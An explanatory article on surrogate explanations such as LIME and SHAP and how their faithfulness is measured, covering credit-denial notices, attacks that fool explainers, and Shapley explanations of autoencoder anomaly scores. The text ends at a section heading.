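# Surrogate explanations for anomaly detectors, reinforcement learners and generative models: what counts as faithful

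## Surrogate explanations and how their accuracy is measured

A surrogate explanation explains how a complex machine-learning model behaves by using a simpler model, the surrogate, that imitates it. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of a few input features or a small decision tree. An engineer runs the complex model on many inputs, fits the surrogate to the outputs, and then reads the surrogate. The engineer might find that a particular word raised the score by 0.14, or that a branch sends low incomes to "refuse". The engineer only needs to run the complex model and doesn't need access to its internals.

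Explaining a model through a surrogate makes sense because people can read some models and not others. In a linear model, each feature has one coefficient, whose sign and size give the direction and strength of its influence. A small decision tree is a short sequence of yes-or-no questions. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, rank rule sets, trees and linear models as the most readable and deep neural networks as the least, with the less readable models tending to be more accurate on hard tasks. They also point out that when features correlate, a linear model's coefficients no longer give an adequate picture of what each feature contributes.

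Much of this work concerns classifiers, which already return a number to explain, such as the probability of a class. The number that the surrogate has to reproduce is called the target function. For other systems, someone has to choose which number to explain, because an anomaly detector flags inputs unlike its training data, a reinforcement-learning agent picks actions, and a generator returns text or images. For generated text, this means writing a scalarizer, a function that turns the output into a number. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, can be applied only once that number is defined.

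A surrogate can be local, approximating the model near one input, or global, approximating it over many inputs. A feature can matter a great deal across a dataset but not at all for one loan applicant, or the reverse.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a local linear surrogate to any classifier.

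1. Describe the input by parts a person can recognise. For a text these are its words, each present (1) or absent (0); for an image they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Perturb it: make thousands of altered copies, each with a random subset of the parts switched off.
3. Query the model on every copy and record the score for the class in question.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that lightly altered copies count for more.
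5. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, allowing at most K parts to have a nonzero coefficient.

The coefficients are the explanation. Each one is an attribution, a score for how much that part contributed to the target function. Formally, LIME picks the surrogate

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

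Here $f$ is the complex model, $g$ a candidate from the class $G$ of simple models, $z$ an altered copy, and $z'$ its list of ones and zeros. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as $D$ grows. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity; in LIME's linear version it is infinite for any surrogate with more than K nonzero coefficients. Finding the exact optimum is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select K features with Lasso, a regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those K features by least squares.

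A surrogate's coefficients can be used to estimate how the model's output will change when the input changes. The web page *LIME* gives an example with a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, that sorts newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. For one post, the forest gives atheism a probability of 0.57, and the surrogate's coefficients for the words "Host" and "NNTP" are 0.14 and 0.12. If the surrogate is right, deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the forest's new output is close to that.

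LIME's surrogate can also fit the model poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present and absent patches cannot express that rule, because the tone is in every patch. A model may also be highly nonlinear even close to the input, in which case no linear surrogate fits it well. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's choices of weighting kernel, loss and penalty are heuristic, and proposed deriving them from conditions that an attribution ought to meet.

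### Shapley values and SHAP

Those conditions come from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the $n$ input features, together forming the set $N$, and a characteristic function $v(S)$ gives the target function's value when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

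The term in square brackets is the amount feature $i$ adds when it joins the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all features are put in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average amount feature $i$ adds over all possible orders.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only this division satisfies four axioms at once:

- efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the whole difference between all features present and none;
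- symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value;
- dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero;
- linearity: if a game is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two.

Lundberg and Lee connected Shapley values to LIME. They observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each present feature. They showed that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy (the surrogate equals the model at the input explained), missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution does not fall). They named these attributions SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

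They also showed that a weighted linear regression like LIME's can compute them. This version, Kernel SHAP, has no complexity penalty and gives a copy with $s$ of $M$ features present the weight $(M-1)\,/\,\big[\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)\big]$. The weight is infinite for $s = 0$ and $s = M$, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly when all features are absent and when all are present. The weights are also symmetric. With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature weighs 0.1, the same as a copy that loses one, while a copy that keeps five weighs about 0.0014. Kernel SHAP is therefore a surrogate too, but it is less local than LIME because it weights a nearly empty input as heavily as a nearly intact one.

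A model with two features, $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$, explained at the input (1, 1), shows the difference. If an absent feature is replaced by a reference value of 0, the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is added first contributes nothing and the other contributes 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.5. Yet removing either feature alone lowers the output by 1. The Shapley value is a share of joint credit, and reading it as the effect of removing one feature would underestimate that effect by half.

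Three linear surrogates for this model give the following values at its four on/off points.

| Input | Model | Unweighted fit | Shapley surrogate | Fit without (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The unweighted least-squares fit has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 and an intercept of −0.25. Its R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the fit reproduces, is 2/3. The Shapley surrogate has the same coefficients but an intercept of 0, which makes it exact at both ends but less accurate in the middle, and its R² on the same four points is 1/3. Dropping the most distant point, an extreme form of LIME's weighting, gives coefficients of 1 and 1 and an intercept of −1. This surrogate fits the three remaining points exactly but is badly wrong on the fourth. The attributions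 for the same model at the same input can therefore be 0.5 or 1, depending on the surrogate, and two surrogates with identical attributions can differ twofold in R².

### What it means for a feature to be absent

The example represented an absent feature by setting it to 0. Most models cannot run with an input missing, and retraining one for every subset of features is usually impractical. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, conclude that there is in principle no unique way to simulate absence. The simplest option is to replace the absent feature with a fixed reference value, such as zero or the training mean, but the Shapley values then depend on the reference chosen. Changing the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0), for example, changes the product model's Shapley values at (1, 1) to 0 and 1.

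The alternative is to average over many replacement values. Marginal averaging draws the absent features from the data without regard to the features still present. Conditional averaging draws them only from cases that agree with the present features:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The two coincide when the features are independent of one another, and real features seldom are.

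Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the disagreement with a small example. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so that the model ignores $x_2$, and let the two features always be equal in the data, both 0 or both 1 with even odds. At (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. Marginal averaging attributes all of this difference to $x_1$, while conditional averaging attributes 0.25 to each feature, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Janzing and colleagues reject conditional averaging for this reason. They argue that feeding a value into a program is an intervention, and that intervening on one input leaves the others unchanged. However, marginal averaging runs the model on (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in the data, and the model's output on such inputs may be a poor guide to what it does in use.

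Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions should depend on their purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set them to their averages one by one. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional one. For a linear model, this result follows almost by construction, since marginal attributions measure exactly the effect of moving a feature to its average. In a more informative experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a Lasso model, and found that conditional values recovered more of the 40 than marginal ones did. A biologist searching for genes wants credit to spread across correlated candidates, whereas an applicant asking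 why the bank refused a loan does not.

Researchers have not settled on which average to use by default. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, then approximated it with the marginal one by assuming independence. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent research and in the most common open-source packages, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. A report that gives "SHAP values" is therefore incomplete unless it states which average was used.

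Shapley's uniqueness proof does not determine how to build $v$ from the model. As Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, the axioms constrain only the division once $v$ is chosen. In their diabetes example, a linear model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional Shapley values still gave those seven nonzero attributions, violating the dummy axiom for the model even though it held for $v$.

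### Global surrogate trees

A global surrogate approximates a complex model across all its inputs rather than near a single one. An analyst collects a large set of inputs, labels each with the complex model's output rather than the true answer, and trains a decision tree on those labels. The tree splits the inputs by one feature at a time until each leaf holds cases that the complex model treats alike, and the path to a leaf reads as a rule. The analyst then measures how often the tree and the model agree on inputs that weren't used to fit the tree. A deeper tree agrees more often but is harder to read. Ribeiro and colleagues note that fidelity everywhere would imply fidelity near each input, but that globally faithful explanations which people can still read remain hard to find for complex models. Average agreement can also hide where a surrogate fails. If a tree agrees with the model on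 95% of inputs, the other 5% may all be one kind of case, for which the tree's rules are false.

### Fidelity, faithfulness, accuracy and plausibility

Fidelity is the agreement between surrogate and model on stated comparison inputs, measured by a score such as the R² of 2/3 above. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour, a broader property that fidelity is meant to track. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

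Besides measuring fidelity, researchers can test faithfulness by checking whether an explanation recovers the features a model is known to use. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most 10 features for any prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. The test was made easier by allowing each explanation 10 features, enough to include every feature the classifier used. A model that draws weakly on thousands of inputs can't be tested this way, because it has no short list of correct features to compare with the explanation.

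An explanation's accuracy is separate from the accuracy of the model it explains. One newsgroup classifier in the LIME paper scored 94% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. LIME's explanations showed that the score fell because the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them from the atheism group. The explanations were useful because they correctly showed this reliance on irrelevant words. An explanation that listed theological words would have looked more sensible but misdescribed the classifier.

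An explanation's plausibility is how good it looks to a person, and it can vary independently of the other measures. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it. Afterwards only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations improved the students' judgement. In contrast, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods in high-stakes settings, found that conditional Shapley values significantly inflated analysts' confidence without improving their accuracy. A survey that asks users whether they like an explanation measures only its plausibility.

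None of these measures examines the model's internal computation. On inputs of 0 and 1, a program that multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and a program that returns the smaller of the two give identical outputs, so fitting a surrogate to either program gives the same result. Some theorists require this kind of equivalence through the axiom of implementation invariance, under which any two models with equal outputs must receive equal attributions. Shanklin and colleagues describe a rival standard, on which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation follows it. A surrogate fitted to outputs cannot meet that standard, however high its fidelity, because the fitting doesn't depend on how the model produces those outputs.

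### The choices behind every surrogate

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reviewed 105 works and concluded that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They ask researchers to report the assumptions along with the result. For surrogates of any kind, four choices carry most of the weight:

- The target function. A class probability, its logarithm and the bare decision are different numbers, and a surrogate that is nearly linear in one can fail on another.
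- The comparison inputs. These include what stands in for an absent feature, how far from the original the altered copies may go, and whether they could occur in practice.
- The measure of discrepancy. Squared error punishes a few large misses. The share of matching decisions ignores a miss of any size that leaves the decision unchanged.
- The way of averaging. LIME favours nearby copies, Kernel SHAP favours nearly full and nearly empty ones, and a surrogate tree usually counts every input equally, so that common cases dominate the score and rare ones barely register.

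## Credit decisions: what a fixed class score settles

When a lender in the United States turns down a loan application, it must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and is implemented by a federal rule, Regulation B. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices as their case study and summarize the rule's official interpretation. The reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually scored, and the creditor may not leave out any principal reason. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method for selecting the reasons.

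A bank that scores applicants with a neural network can't read the reasons for a decision directly from the model, so it needs something like a surrogate. Classification suits surrogates well. Suppose a model estimates the probability of default, the lender denies any application above 20%, and the model scores an applicant at 30%. The decision to explain is "deny", and the target function is that class's score, either the default probability or its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The class stays fixed when an analyst alters the application. If clearing an old debt lowers the probability to 15%, the model would now approve, but the analyst still measures support for denial and records a fall of 15 percentage points, or 0.89 in log-odds. The surrogate and model agree if their values for this score are close or, by a coarser test, if both values are on the same side of the threshold.

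The fixed class settles what to measure, but not what a notice means when it names a factor such as a short credit history. It might mean that the score would have fallen without that factor, or that the factor alone was enough for the application to be denied.

### Three tests of the same explanation

Researchers have turned these readings into separate tests. Let $s$ be the score for the fixed class, $x$ the application, $\phi$ a list of attributions, and $R$ the set of features that an explanation names. Write $x^{R}$ for the application with only the features in $R$ kept and the rest set to reference values, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the application with the features in $R$ reset and the rest kept. Then

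$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Infidelity (INFD) measures the difference between the fall in score that the attributions predict and the actual fall when a random change $I$ is subtracted from the input. Sufficiency (SUFF) is the fall in score when only the features the explanation names remain, and comprehensiveness (COMP) is the fall when those features are removed. Low values are good for infidelity and sufficiency, and high values are good for comprehensiveness.

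Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can differ sharply even in a two-feature model. Suppose the score is $s = \max(x_1, x_2)$, a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse, and the input is (1, 1) with a reference of 0. Keeping $x_1$ alone leaves the score at 1, so naming $x_1$ is perfectly sufficient. Removing $x_1$ also leaves the score at 1, so naming $x_1$ has the worst possible comprehensiveness. The results are reversed for the product $x_1 \cdot x_2$, a penalty that applies only if both factors are adverse, because the score falls to 0 in both cases.

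| Penalty applies if | Sufficiency of naming $x_1$ | Comprehensiveness of naming $x_1$ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| either factor is adverse | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) | 0.5, 0.5 |
| both factors are adverse | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) | 0.5, 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in both rows, so an applicant who saw only those values couldn't tell whether fixing one factor would remove the whole penalty or none of it. If the random change always resets a single feature, the Shapley values also have the same infidelity score, 0.25, in both rows.

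Shanklin and colleagues use one model with four features, a score of 20 for the full input, and three candidate attributions to prove that any two of these three criteria can reverse each other's rankings. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test only the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attributions | Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
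|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different set of attributions scores best on each criterion. The attributions in the top row have zero infidelity because they exactly match the change in score when any single feature is removed. But features 1 and 2 on their own keep only 1 of the 20 points, because feature 1 contributes mostly in combination with the others. The model isn't strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score. But the example is constructed, so it doesn't show how often real lending models produce such reversals.

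To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues write every criterion in the same form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ determines which altered inputs the analyst compares with $x$, $\ell$ defines what counts as a favourable response from the model, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number. For infidelity, $\nu$ draws random changes, $\ell$ is the negative squared error, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the mean. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness each use one comparison. They differ in which features they reset and in whether a high or a low score afterwards supports the explanation.

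Shanklin and colleagues call the three choices together a faithfulness specification, and they recover the rankings of eight published criteria by varying those choices. They conclude that the criteria mostly test different claims rather than measure one quantity with different amounts of error, so better estimation can't be expected to bring them together. Someone therefore has to say which claim an explanation makes before anyone can check it. The scheme covers attributions and feature lists for a fixed model, but not tests that retrain the model.

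### How one bank proposed to choose the reasons

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for generating these notices, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure groups related features into factors an applicant would recognise, so that several measures of past borrowing become "credit history". It takes the gap in log-odds between the applicant and a reference profile that the model approves, divides the gap among the factors by their Shapley values, and names the $k$ factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this always selects the notice $N$ that maximises

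$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D \sim \kappa}\Big(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\Big)$$

where $D$ is a random group of factors reset to the reference, and $\kappa$ draws the groups with Kernel SHAP's weights. A notice does well if resetting more of its named factors tends to go with a larger fall in log-odds. Written this way, the procedure contains choices that the bank would have to defend, and Shanklin and colleagues examine two of them.

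One is the reference profile with which the applicant is compared. A notice explains why the lender denied an application it could have approved, which favours a comparison with somebody who only just qualified. This comparison also shows applicants where they fell short, and educating them is one of the notice's legal purposes. The bank's illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor, although the procedure permits a reference close to the threshold. Shanklin and colleagues also cite an example in the official interpretation that compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. This is weaker support, because the interpretation's other example uses the average of all applicants.

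The other choice is how to treat factors that act together, and the credit setting doesn't determine it. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) add 4 to the log-odds, but only in combination, while delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 independently. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice limited to two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation entry alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the utilisation entry were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

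With the same numbers, sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank two of the possible two-factor notices in opposite order. Delinquency and inquiries make the most sufficient notice, since on their own they keep 5.5 of the 9.5 points. Utilisation and delinquency make a more comprehensive notice, since resetting them removes 7 points, compared with 5.5 for delinquency and inquiries.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. If either of two adverse factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open. The regulation doesn't define "principal reason" as the largest share of responsibility, so a bank that uses Shapley shares has to argue for that reading.

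### A lender with something to hide

So far we have assumed that the lender is honest. Congress also required the notices because it expected creditors who must explain their decisions to discriminate less, but the requirement gives a creditor who does discriminate a motive to make its explanations look harmless. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a creditor can do this while continuing to discriminate.

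Their attack exploits the comparison inputs. In their set-up LIME adds random noise to each of an applicant's values, and SHAP swaps some of them for values from typical background profiles. Many of the resulting rows don't look like real applicants. Slack and colleagues trained a random forest to tell real rows from altered ones and used it as a switch:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

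The biased classifier $f$ decides about real people, while the harmless classifier $\psi$ answers most of the queries that LIME and SHAP send.

On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, $f$ used only gender and $\psi$ used the loan rate as a percentage of income. LIME ranked the loan rate first for 91% of held-out applicants, and the attack on SHAP moved gender out of first place for 85%. On COMPAS, which covers 6,172 criminal defendants, $f$ used only race and $\psi$ used an irrelevant feature that Slack and colleagues had added. The attack succeeded for 100% of held-out defendants with LIME and 84% with SHAP.

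SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. The classifier built against LIME made the same decisions as $f$ on every held-out row, but the one built against SHAP matched $f$ on only 80% of German Credit rows, so the lender would have lost a fifth of its intended decisions. When $\psi$ relied on two irrelevant features instead of one, success against SHAP on COMPAS fell to 67%. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that Shapley values add up to the whole difference between a prediction and the average prediction, which spreads credit over several features.

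For one COMPAS defendant, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and its coefficient for the irrelevant feature from 0 to 0.42. The new coefficients correctly describe what $e$ does with altered rows. A surrogate can have excellent fidelity on its comparison inputs and still be wrong about every real case, and no fidelity score computed on those inputs would reveal the error.

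The attack depends on how well the switch detects altered rows. Slack and colleagues varied its F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy on which 1 is perfect. LIME resisted the attack at low scores but became very vulnerable above about 0.8, while SHAP became gradually more vulnerable from about 0.45. Using comparison inputs that resemble real applicants would therefore be a defence, but conditional averaging, one way to get them, assigns importance to features the model ignores when they correlate with features it uses.

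In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME and SHAP values together and found that the combined score resisted the existing attacks better than either method alone. This is weak evidence of robustness because, as they acknowledge, they built no attack against the combined score. Multiplying also misrepresents any feature to which both methods give a negative value, because its combined score is positive.

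### Unrealistic inputs in honest tests

Unrealistic inputs also cause problems without an adversary. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both query the model on inputs with features missing. If the model has never seen such inputs, a large change in its score may reflect how unfamiliar the input is rather than how important the missing features were. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, report that a standard removal test sometimes gave random explanations better scores than explanations that matched the known answer.

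An earlier remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), retrains the model on data with the supposedly important features removed. The pattern of removed features can then reveal the class by itself, and every explanation method needs its own retrained model. Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune the model once, on inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ masked at random. Because the masks are random, they carry no information from any explanation. The test then removes a random selection of the features that the explanation names, up to a fraction $\beta$ of all features. For example, if there are 100 features, the explanation names 40 and $\beta$ = 0.1, a test that would otherwise have removed 20 features removes 10.

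To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues degraded an explanation method with increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew in advance how the versions should rank. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier tests did. The researchers didn't report results on credit data. The test also runs on a fine-tuned copy of the model, while a lender's notice has to describe the model that made the decision. The result carries over only if the fine-tuned copy still relies on the same features.

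Some removal tests work so much like the explanation methods they evaluate, such as LIME, that a high score may reflect only the shared procedure. Manna and Sett (2024) raise this problem in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, and using realistic inputs doesn't solve it.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that better tests don't solve the problem with surrogates. If a surrogate agreed with the model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any useful surrogate must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person reading an explanation can't know whether it is one of the wrong ones.

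Rudin also argues that a surrogate's agreement with a model doesn't establish which features the model uses. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A surrogate could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, and that rule would misinform a defendant about how the model works. Slack and colleagues engineered the reverse case, in which the model used race and the surrogate didn't. Rudin would call such surrogates summaries of predictions, and wants lenders and courts to use models that people can read instead. For rearrest, she reports that a three-rule model using age and the number of past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary system in use. She has worked on financial risk, among other fields, and says she hasn't yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black box.

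Her argument that explanations must be wrong is too strong for local explanations. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that a decision tree may be too large to grasp, while any single prediction follows one short path from root to leaf. That path explains the prediction exactly. A neural network has no such path, so the example shows that an exact local explanation can exist, but not that LIME or SHAP provides one.

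Other defenders of post-hoc explanations accept that they are inaccurate but deny that this matters much. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, and another in which radiologists working with highlighted X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the AI system alone. Although a clinician can use a tool that helps on average, average benefit is a poor defence of a denial notice, which has to be right about one applicant.

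*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that readable models are simplifications too, since they simplify the world much as a surrogate simplifies a model. That is true, but a lender's notice concerns the model rather than the world, and a short scorecard shows exactly how it computes a score. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) makes a better argument against relying on models designed to be readable, which is that researchers have often found the explanations they provide to be unfaithful. Its example is attention, the weights with which a language model combines parts of its input. That should worry anyone who builds a neural network to be interpretable, but it hardly applies to the kind of scorecard lenders have used for decades.

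Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, takes a position between the two camps. Like many useful falsehoods in science, the ideal gas law misdescribes its subject, treating gas particles as if they never interacted. On the account of idealisation Sullivan applies, this is legitimate because the interactions make almost no difference to the result at low pressure and high temperature. By that standard, an explanation may distort whatever made no difference to the decision, and Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance methods often fail to meet it. A notice that merges several measures of past borrowing into "credit history" could meet the standard, but LIME's account of the rigged German Credit classifier could not, because it replaced the one feature that decided each application.

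## Autoencoders: explaining an anomaly score with Shapley values

A lender can train a model on past loans with known outcomes, but an engineer looking for fraud, intrusions or failing machines usually has few labelled examples of trouble and a long record of normal operation. Engineers therefore often train a detector on the normal record alone. The detector gives each new input an anomaly score, which is higher for inputs that are less like the training data. An alarm has no predicted class to determine which number to explain, as a loan denial does.

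### How an autoencoder scores an input

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. One half, the encoder $f$, compresses the features into a smaller set of numbers, and the other half, the decoder $g$, expands those numbers back into a full copy. Training adjusts both halves until the copies of normal inputs are as close to the originals as possible. The narrow middle can't carry every feature separately, so the network has to rely on regularities in the normal data, such as two temperatures that rise and fall together. When an input breaks those regularities, the copy comes out wrong. The size of the mistake, the reconstruction error, serves as the anomaly score:

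$$e(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2 = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $x'_i$ is the reconstructed value of feature $i$. The engineer sets a threshold and investigates every input above it.

Suppose two features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the autoencoder has a single linear unit in the middle. The best such network reconstructs each feature as the average of the two. It reproduces (1, 1) perfectly but turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), for an error of 1 on each feature and a total of 2. The average total on normal data is 0.1, so (3, 1) stands out. The two errors are equal, although 3 is a much rarer value than 1. The network also reproduces (10, 10) perfectly, because its error only measures departures from the relation between the features, and it extends that relation to values of any size.

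### Four numbers an analyst could explain

An analyst explaining the alarm for (3, 1) could choose from at least four target functions. The table gives the Shapley values for each, with absent features set to a reference value of 0.

| Target function | Value at (3, 1) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error, $(x_1 - x_2)^2/2$ | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Error on feature 1, $(x_1 - x_2)^2/4$ | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
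| Reconstruction of feature 1, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Flag: 1 if the total error exceeds 1.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Feature 2's exact attribution is negative, positive or zero depending on the target. It is negative for the total error because feature 2's value of 1 is closer to feature 1's value of 3 than the reference is. It is positive for the reconstruction of feature 1 because feature 2 raises that reconstruction from 1.5 to 2. This also brings the reconstruction closer to the true value of 3, so an analyst has to know whether the reconstruction is too low or too high before interpreting the sign. The attribution is zero for the flag because (3, 0) would also have been flagged.

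The rows also differ on feature 1. It accounts for more than the whole anomaly in the total error, but it seems to help in its own reconstruction, because its high value pulls the reconstruction up towards 3. The rows differ because $x_1$ enters the error twice, as an input to the network and as the value that the reconstruction should match, and explaining only the reconstruction leaves out the second role.

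An operator sees the flag, but it is an awkward target for a local surrogate. If no altered copy's error falls below the threshold, the flag equals 1 for every copy and every coefficient is zero, however much the error varied.

With categorical data, the analyst also has to decide what counts as one feature. In *Attributable Decomposition of Deep Learning Anomaly Detection in Financial Statements*, Tripathi works with a city government's payment records, whose 11 attributes become 8,565 columns once each possible category has its own column. An auditor wants to know whether the vendor or the amount was odd, so a score for a single column is too fine to be useful. Tripathi therefore adds up the errors of an attribute's columns to get the error for that attribute.

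### Explaining each badly copied feature

In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) use a four-step procedure to explain the reconstruction of single features.

1. Rank the features by the size of their errors and keep the largest, until together they account for a chosen share of the total. For display to analysts they used 80%, which they found by trial and error.
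2. For each feature kept, run Kernel SHAP with that feature's reconstructed value as the target function, and attribute it to the other features.
3. Sort the attributions by direction. If the true value is above the reconstructed one, features with negative attributions pushed the copy further off and count as contributing to the anomaly, while features with positive attributions count as offsetting it. If the true value is below, the signs swap.
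4. Show the analyst a table with the contributing features in red and the offsetting ones in blue.

Their example is a prescription for a large amount of painkillers to a 30-year-old man. The rescaled amount is 1, but the network reconstructs it as 0.01. His age, his lack of other illnesses and a previous prescription five days earlier all push the reconstruction down. A recent car accident pushes it up, and an analyst who sees this might decide that the prescription was reasonable. A list of reconstruction errors alone would show that the amount was odd, but not the context that made it so.

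Antwarg and colleagues also used SHAP to explain the total error, by adding a layer to the network that sums the errors. In most cases the features with the highest SHAP values also had the highest errors. They took this as reassurance that SHAP works on autoencoders. It is also a reason to doubt that SHAP on the total error is worth the extra computation, since the individual errors are already computed for the anomaly score and can be ranked directly.

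Kernel SHAP needs values to replace absent features. Antwarg and colleagues in effect used marginal averaging, taking these values from a background set of 200 rows that they picked from the dataset without any particular criteria.

### What the tests found

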